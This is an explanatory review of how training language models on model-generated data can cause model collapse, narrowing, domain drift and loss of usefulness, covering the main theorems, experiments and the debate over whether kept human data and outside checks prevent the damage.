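# Training AI models on their own outputs: what improves, what is lost, and how to tell

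## How models are trained on their own outputs, and the ways they can get worse

Self-training means training an AI model on text, solutions or judgments that the model itself, or an earlier model, produced. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this partly on purpose and partly because model-written text has spread across the web pages they train on. They do it on purpose because expert-made training data is expensive and hard to scale, and because human feedback may stop being informative once a model performs about as well as the people giving it (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, 2026). A model trained this way may improve on whatever the training rewards and get worse at things nobody checks.

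In a self-training loop, a model produces data, developers train a model on that data, and the resulting model produces the data for the next round. Each round is called a generation. In each generation, developers can either replace the earlier data with the new outputs or accumulate data by keeping all of it and adding the new outputs.

### What a model learns from text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible stretch of text. In a toy example from Stanford's CS324 course, a model might give "the mouse ate the cheese" a probability of 0.02, "the cheese ate the mouse" 0.01, and "mouse the the cheese ate" 0.0001. The difference between the first two reflects knowledge of the world, and the much lower probability of the third reflects grammar. In practice, the model works through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky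 and Martin, 2026), a simplified model continuing "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and two other words the rest. To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and draws again.

Training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next at each position in an existing text. The procedure is the same regardless of who wrote the text. If an earlier model wrote it, training pulls the new model toward the old model's probabilities, as reflected in whichever samples happened to end up in the data.

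*RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a fair die to show why that last qualification matters. Suppose ten rolls happen to include no 2. If the die is reweighted to match those rolls, the probability of a 2 becomes zero, so no later generation of rolls can contain one. Any given face has about a 16% chance of not appearing in ten rolls, and the chance that at least one of the six is missing is about 73%. Language models train on far more than ten samples, so common words are safe, but language also contains a great many rare facts, words and constructions (the tail of the distribution), and any of these can be missed and lost in the same way. Imperfect fitting adds further error, because a model may lack the capacity to match its data, or training may miss the best settings.

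The only way to get the 2 back is to roll the original die again. So the results of any self-training loop depend a good deal on what information still reaches it from outside the model.

### Four kinds of loop

Developers can train models on model-written text without intending to. People publish the text, a crawler collects the pages, and a developer trains the next model on the crawl. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector over pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that supplies much of the text in training sets. In their July 2026 sample of 10,000 English-language pages, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The second figure is less reliable. According to the methodology Pew Research Center published with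 the essay, only 10% to 15% of pages have a detectable date, and those pages aren't a random subset of the web. The detector also flags around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, and most of these are presumably false alarms.

Neither number is the share of model text in a training set, because developers first filter crawls for quality, and the filters may favour some parts of the web over others. This matters because signs of AI authorship were about ten times as common on .com pages as on .edu or .gov pages. A lot of outside information still enters this loop. Most of the crawl is human writing, and people usually had a reason for publishing the machine-written part, which is a weak form of selection.

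A developer can select much more strictly by having the model attempt problems and keeping only the attempts that pass a verifier, meaning a check that does not depend on the model's own opinion. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* with CommonsenseQA, which consists of five-option questions such as where you put your grapes just before checking out. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions. They discarded the attempts whose answers didn't match the answer key, trained on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model until scores levelled off. The full method reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. For programming problems, test cases can replace the answer key, as in *V-STaR* (2024).

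The questions, the ten examples and one correct answer per question came from outside the model. The answer key provides fairly little information because it can be used to check only the final choice, not the reasoning. A random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning will end up in the training data. In the simple version of the loop, the model also learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, and Zelikman and colleagues found that it eventually stopped solving new ones. To address this, they showed the model the right answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that leads to that answer, and trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed.

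Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same sort of verifier, but its result serves as a reward. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the accepted attempts more probable and the rejected ones less so. The model therefore learns from failures too, provided some attempts succeed. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a well-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They took a pretrained model, skipped the usual step of having it imitate worked solutions, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a simple output format. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the chance that a single attempt was correct rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model generated the reasoning that training reinforced, but the problems, the answers, the format rule and the human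 text in the pretraining data came from outside the model.

Without an answer key, the model also has to supply the judgments. In self-play, a model generates its own opponents, partners or problems, and in self-grading, it acts as its own judge or produces its own answer key. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a cycle of proposing tasks, solving them and evaluating the solutions, and a single model can fill all of these roles. In one of its examples, mathematics models trained on labels generated in the loop. The larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from an average of 45.3 to 50.6 by the third iteration, but further rounds either helped only marginally or lowered the score.

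Such a loop may take in very little from outside, perhaps only a few seed tasks, but that input can matter. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 queries under each of several conditions and estimated how many distinct meanings each set contained. GPT-5.5 scored 11.1 with no seeds, while the most effective way of supplying a pool of existing instructions reached 29.1. Written grading criteria are another outside input. On 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the right response only 36% of the time, which is below chance, and 75% of the time when given criteria.

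Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement allows outside verifiers and even teacher models, so long as the loop runs without continuing human labour. A system that uses a proof checker and one that only grades its own outputs can therefore both count as self-improving.

### Entropy, perplexity and the two pass rates

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are. A fair die has an entropy of about 2.6 bits, and a die that always lands on 4 has an entropy of zero. A language model with very low entropy gives nearly the same output every time.

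Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. A model that gives each of a die's six faces an equal chance has a perplexity of 6 on a record of rolls. The reweighted die from earlier, which gives a 2 no chance, has infinite perplexity on any record that contains a 2. Entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, whereas perplexity also depends on the text being predicted. To detect lost rare cases, that text has to be one the model did not write. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently.

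For problems with checkable answers, pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. Training can raise one and lower the other. In an invented example with ten problems, a model starts with a 30% chance on every attempt at every problem, so its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is about 97%. After training, it always solves four of the problems and never solves the other six, so its pass@1 rises to 40% and its pass@10 drops to 40%.

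### Four ways to get worse

People often call any harm from self-training "collapse". *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), for instance, describes research on "template collapse", in which a reasoning model trained for a long time on its own consensus answers starts to ignore the prompt and give a fixed answer. This is different from the problem in the die example, and at least four outcomes need separate names.

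Model collapse is a process in which models match the original data less and less over successive generations, losing rare cases first. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the phenomenon its standard definition in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* and demonstrated it in a small language model. They distinguish early collapse, when the model begins to lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, when it settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has far less variation.

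Narrowing is a fall in the variety of what a model produces, whether or not its average score falls. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) repeatedly trained three open models on their own answers to problems with known solutions. One of them, Mistral-7B, improved from 61.8% to 72.8% on school mathematics problems. Across their experiments, though, both the variety of solutions and performance on problems unlike the training set fell as pass@1 rose.

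Domain drift occurs when a model improves in some subjects or skills and gets worse in others. DeepSeek-R1, the follow-up to R1-Zero, showed a mild case during its development. A stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised its AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but its score on Arena-Hard, which uses a GPT-4 model to judge responses to open-ended requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Later training on a broader mix of data and rewards raised the Arena-Hard score above 77.0.

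The remaining outcome is a loss of human-relevant performance. This is how well a model serves the purposes of the people who use it, as shown by their results or by qualified human judgment. R1-Zero's answers were often right, but Guo and colleagues report that its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. That may not matter to someone who only wants the final number, but it will matter to a student trying to follow the working. A verifier that compares final answers with a key cannot detect this problem.

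These outcomes are distinct, though they can occur together and probably often do. An invented example, with made-up numbers, may make the differences clearer. In it, four different self-training loops each produce a version of a tutoring model for algebra and history.

| Version (invented) | Perplexity on human text about rare topics | Distinct correct methods in 20 attempts at an algebra problem | Algebra pass@1 | History pass@1 | Students who later solve a similar problem alone |
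|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Collapse | 45 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Narrowing | 20 | 1 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Domain drift | 20 | 6 | 75% | 45% | 50% |
| Loss of human-relevant performance | 20 | 6 | 75% | 75% | 35% |

The collapsed version has become worse at subjects such as medieval land law, which neither the tests nor these students cover. The narrowed version solves more algebra problems than before, but it uses the same method for all of them. The version with domain drift has the same average over the two subjects as the original, so reporting only the average would hide the change. The last version has the best scores in the table, so a developer who tracked only pass@1 would release it, even though it skips so many steps that students can't follow it.

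Researchers disagree about how much self-training harms models in practice. Shumailov and colleagues argue that indiscriminate training on model outputs irreversibly damages later models. Others think self-training is safe as long as developers keep human data in the mix and check the outputs against something outside the model. A third view, close to Wu and colleagues' own, is that self-training does improve what developers measure but makes models worse in ways they don't measure.

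## The case that training on model outputs degrades models

Researchers who hold this view think that self-training degrades models by default, and that a steady supply of new human data prevents it. Shumailov and colleagues call the process inevitable even under almost ideal learning conditions. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, conclude that without enough fresh real data in each generation, future models are "doomed" to lose quality or diversity. They named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease, and described a doomsday scenario in which it poisons the entire internet's data. The view is still current. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data (data made by models), and even a small proportion of such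 data can induce it.

The simple argument for the claim about purely synthetic data holds up well, but the claim about small proportions of synthetic data depends much more on assumptions about the data.

### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is sampling error, which removed the 2 from the die. It also makes common cases turn up slightly too often or too rarely, and it would disappear only with infinitely many samples.

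A model may also be too limited to represent its data. Suppose the data form two clusters, one around 0 and one around 10, and the model can only fit a single bell curve. The best fit is centred near 5, so the model will produce many values where there were hardly any data. If the next model is also a single bell curve, it can match those values perfectly, so this limitation on its own adds no further error.

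The third error comes from the training procedure and can occur even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The usual method of adjusting a model in small steps favours some solutions over others, and the quantity it minimises may not be quite the right one.

All machine learning involves these errors. They compound in a self-training loop because each model is trained only on the previous model's outputs. A model that overfits may give a high probability to sentences that never occur in the original data. It will then generate such sentences, and nothing in the next model's training data marks them as mistakes. A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help, because it can fit the noise more closely as well as the true distribution.

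*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues more broadly that degradation is inevitable. It defines any change in a model's predictions caused by training on its own outputs as forgetting, so degradation follows by definition, an explanation the paper itself calls tautological. The argument doesn't settle much, because this definition can't separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

### How fast sampling error adds up

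Sampling error alone is enough to make very simple models collapse, and we can calculate how fast they do. In one such model, we draw n values from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. We then draw n values from the new distribution and repeat.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the n values from their own mean. The values lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average only 1 − 1/n times the true variance. After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. With n = 100, the variance falls by an average of 1% per generation, and after 100 generations about 37% is expected to remain (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

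Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the estimator's bias, but Shumailov et al. and Alemohammad et al. both proved that the variance still shrinks to zero, with probability 1, when every generation uses unbiased estimates. This happens even though the expected variance never changes, because the errors multiply. If one generation halves the variance and another raises it by half, 75% is left. Over many generations, the variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average from falling. With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the unbiased estimator, and about 13% with maximum likelihood.

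These results assume that the sample size, n, stays fixed and that each generation is trained only on the previous generation's outputs. Even then, the process can be slow. The expected variance takes about n generations to fall to 37% of its original value, so with a million samples per generation, 100 generations would reduce it by only about 0.01%. If collapse threatens models trained on very large datasets, the threat must come from rare cases or from something stronger than sampling error.

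Rare cases disappear much faster. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that it never appears in a training set of 1,000 samples is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. As with the die, an event that disappears once can never return. An event that survives may well have appeared only once, and it then has the same 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation. The chance that the event has been lost is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten.

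With 10,000 samples, the chance of missing this event in one generation is only about 1 in 22,000. But an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 now has the 37% chance of vanishing, so a larger sample moves the problem to rarer events.

If the loop runs long enough, only one event remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each event's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so the 1-in-1,000 event eventually vanishes with probability 0.999. Their argument assumes a model that reproduces its sample exactly. A neural language model never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a lost case becomes very improbable rather than impossible.

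### The early experiments

To test this on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia text from the wikitext2 dataset. This reduced its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. They then divided the training text into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. They ran each experiment five times.

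In one arm, they kept none of the original data after the first generation, and perplexity on the original task rose from 20 to 28. The main text doesn't explain why the starting figure is lower than the 34 for the first fine-tuned model. In the other arm, they added a random 10% of the original data in every generation and found only "minor degradation". This arm also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so comparing the two arms doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

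Later generations produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, and also more that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Much of the output was repetitive, so the researchers tried penalising repetition, which roughly doubled the perplexity.

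A perplexity of 28 is a good deal worse than 20, but far better than the 115 of the model before fine-tuning. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models can learn some of the task from generated data. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random. This discards rare wordings in every generation, so sampling error probably explains only part of the damage.

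Alemohammad and colleagues varied this kind of selection directly in image generators, including StyleGAN2 trained on photographs of faces and a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits. They trained the models from scratch in each generation. Image generators usually have a setting that keeps their output close to their most typical images, and people use it because the results look better. The researchers measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity by recall, roughly the share of real images that the generator could have produced.

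When each generation trained only on faithful samples from earlier generations, both quality and diversity fell, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. When the researchers favoured typical images instead, quality held steady or improved, but diversity fell even faster. The digits stayed realistic while the handwriting converged towards a single version of each numeral. Someone inspecting the images one at a time would have missed this narrowing.

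New real data helped more than reused real data. Keeping all the original face photographs, along with a growing pool of images from earlier generations, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Adding enough new photographs or digits in each generation could prevent the decline. Performance in these loops then settled at a level that depended on the mix of data and the strength of selection, but not on the quality of the first model. In simulations with bell curves, a modest amount of synthetic data improved results because it carried information from earlier real samples. Too much made results worse, and stronger selection lowered the amount at which this happened.

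Both experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of 2026, and neither loop checked outputs for correctness. Later research has also made the warnings more conditional. According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a verifier or fresh real data can prevent the decline. Alemohammad later co-wrote Neon, a method listed in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (2026) that improves image generators by extrapolating in the opposite direction from self-training. Some critics object that the early studies mostly replaced old data, whereas real datasets accumulate (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*). Others object that researchers use the word "collapse" too loosely (*Position* (2025), subtitled "Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think").

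### What synthetic data do to scaling laws

Developers tend to train each new model on more data, and they expect its error to fall according to a scaling law, in which error shrinks as a power of the amount of data. Synthetic data could therefore do harm without increasing a model's error, if the error falls less than expected.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, derived how a scaling law changes when the generator's tail is missing. They assume that the things to be learned, such as words, facts or skills, follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each item has one right answer, and the learner has unlimited memory and gets an item right exactly when it has seen it before. With real data, its error after T samples falls in proportion to T^(−(1 − 1/β)). For β = 1.5 this is T^(−1/3), so halving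 the error takes eight times as much data.

Now suppose the generator never produces anything rarer than its k-th most common item. Developers often cause this themselves by restricting each draw to the most probable words. A finite training set has a similar effect, because a generator trained on T₀ samples will mostly have seen items down to a rank of about T₀^(1/β). Ignoring constant factors, the error of a learner trained on the generator's output is

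T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1)).

The second term doesn't depend on T, so more synthetic text can't reduce it. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the missing items make up about 2.4% of the original data. The learner will always fail on them, so its error levels off at about 2.4% after tens of thousands of samples. If several generations each lose part of the tail through finite sampling, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

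If even a small share π of the data is real, the error still levels off for a while, but it starts falling again once T passes roughly k^β/π, at about the rate the real samples would achieve alone. In the example above, with 2% real data, that happens at around 1.6 million samples. The error falls again because the real data contain the missing items, which eventually appear in a large enough sample.

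Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on completions of about 2.2 million short Wikipedia passages. Extra data helped less when the completions came from a model, and the second generation's text was much less useful than the first's. Mixing in 2% of the original data significantly reduced the damage. They caution that the clean recovery in the theorem requires each item to have one right answer. In ordinary text, several words can follow the same context, and a mixture of real and synthetic text, however large, gets the frequencies of those words slightly wrong.

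*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) then proved that any fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving, even if the rest of the training set is real. This seems at first to contradict the result about small shares of real data.

The proof concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d input features, and it assumes that the features follow a normal distribution. Real examples follow one set of weights and synthetic examples another, and both contain random noise of variance σ². The constant c² is the average squared difference between the predictions that the two sets of weights give. If a share p of the n training examples is synthetic, and n is much larger than d, the error on real data is approximately

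σ²d/n + p²c².

More data reduce the first term, because random errors cancel out, but not the second, because the synthetic examples are all wrong in the same direction. The fitted weights end up a fraction p of the way from the true weights to the wrong ones, which gives an error of p²c². Dohmatob and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified neural network in which only the last layer learns. They also found that giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the problem, and that the best weight for those examples approaches zero as data become plentiful.

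The result is "strong" because mixing in real data doesn't remove the floor, but the floor may be very low. With 1% synthetic data, the example in the abstract, the floor is one ten-thousandth of c². If d is 100 and both σ² and c² are 1, the ordinary error from noise doesn't fall to that level until there are a million examples. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result for a share of 0.1%, where the floor would be a hundred times lower. A small share of synthetic data can therefore, in theory, stop more data from improving a model without causing noticeable harm at any realistic scale.

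The most important assumption is that the gap between real and synthetic data stays fixed. If better generators make c² smaller, the floor falls too. The theorem also defines "synthetic" data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so it applies equally to examples that people have systematically mislabeled. The theorem is therefore about persistent bias, which model outputs may or may not have.

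Experiments on language models support the theorem only in part. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and generated children's stories. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed improvement, and they expected improvement to stall or nearly stall with more data. However, another language model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote the original stories, which came from the BabiStories dataset. This fits the theorem's definitions, but the experiment therefore shows how imperfectly one model imitates another and doesn't directly show a loss of human writing.

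Larger models didn't avoid the problem. Among GPT-2 models trained only on generated stories, the larger ones did better than the smallest when there were fewer than about 10 billion tokens, but worse when there were more than about 30 billion.

The two theorems are compatible because they assume different faults in the synthetic data. In *A Tale of Tails*, the generator omits rare items but makes no errors in what it includes, so real examples can fill the gaps. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the generator makes consistent errors, which real examples can only dilute. Text from actual models presumably has both faults. How much human data a training loop needs therefore depends on which fault dominates, and removing mistakes may matter more than reducing the share of model text.

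### Loss of variety in language

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety directly rather than error. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a larger relative of the model Shumailov and colleagues used, to write news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. For each task, they trained the first model on human writing and each of the next five only on the previous model's output, starting from a new copy of the base model each time.

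The table shows three of their measures. The first is the percentage of three-word sequences in a sample that are distinct. The other two measure how much texts differ from one another in sentence structure and in meaning. Each cell gives the scores for human writing, the first model and the sixth model.

| Task | Distinct three-word sequences | Variety of sentence structure | Variety of meaning |
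|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 / 68.5 / 49.2 | 3.17 / 1.65 / 0.82 | 46.6 / 47.2 / 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 / 48.3 / 29.5 | 4.52 / 3.80 / 4.10 | 40.4 / 39.4 / 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 / 44.2 / 38.6 | 4.84 / 4.23 / 1.96 | 43.7 / 41.4 / 42.5 |

Wording became much less varied, while meaning changed little. Guo, Shang and colleagues conclude that creative tasks suffer most. The story models lost more than half of their variety in sentence structure between the first and sixth generations, which supports this conclusion. The figures for wording are less clear, because the abstracts lost a larger share of their distinct word sequences than the stories did.

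Most of the loss of variety in the stories' wording also came before any self-training. The score fell from 70.6 to 44.2 in the first model, which was trained on human stories, and then by less than 6 points over the next five generations. The initial drop presumably occurred because the model was small and the sampling settings favoured probable words.

Perplexity did not reveal these losses. In the story task it fell from 14.1 to 2.7, which would normally count as an improvement. The researchers used it to check how well the models fitted their training data, and they interpret the fall as a possible sign of overfitting to increasingly uniform text.

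They also tried two changes to the story loop. Adding fresh human stories in each generation, equal to 10% of the original training set, barely slowed the decline. Selecting for quality reduced variety, as it had with the images. Discarding the 20% of outputs that a separate model rated least acceptable as English made the decline considerably worse, probably because such filters tend to keep ordinary sentences.

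*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) complicates the evidence on how quickly variety disappears. Liu and Han ran self-training loops on eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found that the fast loss of variety came from how the software handled random numbers. Programs that generate text use random numbers to choose words, and a setting called a seed determines which numbers they get. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, giving one seed to a whole batch of requests makes every request use the same random numbers. A word favored by those numbers is then likely to appear at the same position in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the word more probable, and if the next round reuses the seed, the same numbers favor the word again.

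When Liu and Han reused the same seed over three generations, the share of distinct four-word sequences in the output of one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When they changed the seed in each generation, the share ended at about 0.95. Across the seven models that lost variety quickly, the share fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with a reused seed, but stayed at 0.98 or above when every request had its own seed.

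This fault probably doesn't explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, since ordinary beam search makes no random draws. But it may affect other work. Liu and Han found copied text consistent with it in data released from a peer-reviewed study of collapse in Gemma-2-27B, a model several times larger than their own.

Even with the seeds fixed, five of the eight models drifted slowly in the loops, as the theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations, although their outputs kept scoring high for variety of wording.

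## The case that kept human data and outside checks prevent the damage

Developers normally keep their old data when they collect more, and they filter or check model outputs before training on them. Most of the experiments in which models collapsed left out both steps. On this view, these steps make self-training safe, and training on checked outputs can produce a better model than training on the available human data alone. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions come from implausible set-ups, above all deleting the earlier data in every generation. Real training sets have grown instead. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion.

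Good evidence shows that keeping human data and using outside checks stop errors from growing without limit. The evidence on rare cases is more limited, and very little research covers how useful the models are to people.

### Why keeping old data limits the error

The main theoretical result comes from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, in which Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied linear regression, the setting of the strong-collapse theorem. People label T examples, each with d features, and the labels contain random noise of variance σ². The first model fits its weights to these labels by least squares. Its expected error on new examples, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

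E = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

This model then labels the same T examples, again with noise of variance σ², and the next model learns from those labels.

If the new labels replace the old ones, each model learns only from labels its predecessor generated and adds its own fitting error. These errors are independent and each has expected size E, so the expected total after n generations is nE.

If the labels accumulate, the model fits n batches at once. Every batch has the same inputs, so the result is the average of the weights that each batch would give alone. The newest batch alone would give the previous model's weights plus a fresh error. The previous model's weights are already the average over the other n − 1 batches, so the new average equals those weights plus 1/n of the fresh error. Squaring turns 1/n into 1/n², and the total error is

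E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E.

The table gives the error as a multiple of E. *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) had already proved the formula for the first row. Gerstgrasser and colleagues give the formulas for the second and third rows, and the last two rows follow from the same averaging argument.

| What each new model trains on | 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations |
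|---|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest outputs only, with a larger batch each time | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original human labels and all outputs so far | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The same, plus a new batch of human labels each time | 1 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| All the human labels from the row above, without the outputs | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The second row controls for dataset size. An accumulating dataset grows, and a bigger dataset reduces error whatever it contains, but error still rises slowly when only the size increases.

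The third row shows how this result fits with the strong-collapse theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues, in which a fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving. After 100 generations, the accumulating model has 100 times as much data as the first model but is still somewhat worse, whereas the same amount of human data would have reduced the error to a hundredth of E. Accumulation therefore prevents runaway error, but the model stays less accurate than one trained on the same amount of human data.

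In the fourth row, the error keeps falling even though half of the new data are synthetic, because the model that produces the synthetic labels is also learning from new human labels. The theorem's floor on the error depends on the gap between real and synthetic data staying fixed, and here the gap shrinks. After 100 generations, however, the error is still about three times what it would be if the developer trained on the same human labels alone.

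Defenders of self-training can fairly reply that nobody has 100 times as much human data. But in this simple setting, unchecked outputs don't help even when human data are scarce, since the third row never falls below 1. Keeping human data can therefore explain why a loop does little harm, but not why it would improve a model.

### Experiments with accumulating data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with between 9 million and about 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for the next generation to train on. The researchers measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on stories the models hadn't seen. By the fourth generation, loss had risen by 0.53 to 0.66 when new stories replaced the old ones, and had fallen by 0.07 to 0.14 when stories accumulated. The smallest model's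 loss started at 1.82 and ended at 2.39 with replacement and 1.74 with accumulation. When the researchers enlarged the replacement set to the size of the accumulated one, that model's loss ended at 2.18.

The models trained by replacement also wrote worse stories. In one third-generation sample, a mother explains that "if you're not sure, the lumber is special."

The small improvement under accumulation may have come from extra training steps rather than from anything the models learned from the generated stories. A larger dataset means more steps, and the models had gone through their data only once. With a fifth of the data, three further generations of accumulation reduced the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while going through the original stories three times instead of once reduced it to 1.99.

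This experiment also used no human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories. The result is evidence for keeping the original data, whether or not humans wrote it.

Results for other kinds of model were similar. The loss of a molecular-structure generator stayed roughly constant over eight generations when data accumulated. In a test on pictures of faces, an image model trained by replacement could eventually produce only one kind of image. The model trained on accumulated data could still reproduce glasses and hats when given a picture that contained them, but they appeared less often in the new faces it generated. This model avoided collapse by the paper's own standard but still showed a mild loss of rare cases.

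Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, compared three ways of using data in three settings: fitting bell curves in several dimensions, estimating a distribution by placing a small bump on each data point, and fine-tuning language models. Replacing all the data led to collapse in every setting. Training on all the accumulated data kept the models stable, even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

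In the third arrangement, data accumulated but each model trained on a sample of fixed size, and test loss rose slowly. Developers may well end up training this way, because computing budgets limit how much of a growing pool they can use. If each generation adds as much data as the original set contained, only a tenth of the sample comes from the original set once the pool holds ten batches.

### When a plateau counts as collapse

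The first two views disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. The researchers who coined the term Model Autophagy Disorder reported that keeping the original face photographs only delayed their image generator's decline. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the error in that experiment doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers treated any rise in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that grows without limit, and read the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

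Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or growth without limit. Four concern the distribution of a model's outputs: variance shrinking to nothing, whole clusters vanishing or blending together, rare cases disappearing, or the appearance of outputs that the real data would never contain. The eighth is a change in the scaling law.

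They apply the same reading to the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiment, in which perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This isn't collapse by several of the definitions, though most developers would be unhappy with a model whose perplexity was 50% higher.

The theorem about accumulating data rules out only unlimited growth in average error. A model could still lose the rare cases in its data, which is how collapse begins under Shumailov and colleagues' definition. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that this threat is real, and they want researchers to focus less on catastrophic scenarios and more on the loss of diversity that is already happening.

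### What one real data point achieves

A King's College London press release from May 2026, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, makes a much stronger claim, that as little as one data point from the outside world can prevent collapse "in all cases". The study behind it appeared in *Physical Review Letters*. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), the study's preprint, says more cautiously that one outside point in each generation may be enough, depending on the model.

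The proof covers exponential families, a class of simple distributions that a few averages determine completely. Maximum likelihood sets the model's averages equal to those of its data. In a loop with no outside data, the averages therefore drift at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, until they reach an extreme they can't leave, just as repeated resampling eventually leaves only one event.

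The Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of letters that arrive in a day, shows what the outside point changes. Its only parameter is its mean. Let the true mean be μ, and suppose that each generation trains on M counts from the previous model and one new real count. Sampling noise moves the fitted mean by a random amount with a variance of about μ/M, while the real count pulls it, on average, about 1/M of the way back towards μ. Once the loop has settled, the variance V of the fitted mean satisfies

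V = (1 − 1/M)²V + μ/M,

which gives V ≈ μ/2 when M is large.

The variance, μ/2, does not depend on M, so one real observation still matters among a billion synthetic ones. But μ/2 is also the variance we would get by fitting a model to only two real observations. If the true mean is 4, the fitted mean will typically be off by about 1.4, however much synthetic data the loop contains. More generally, using m real observations per generation is as accurate as fitting a model to 2m real observations.

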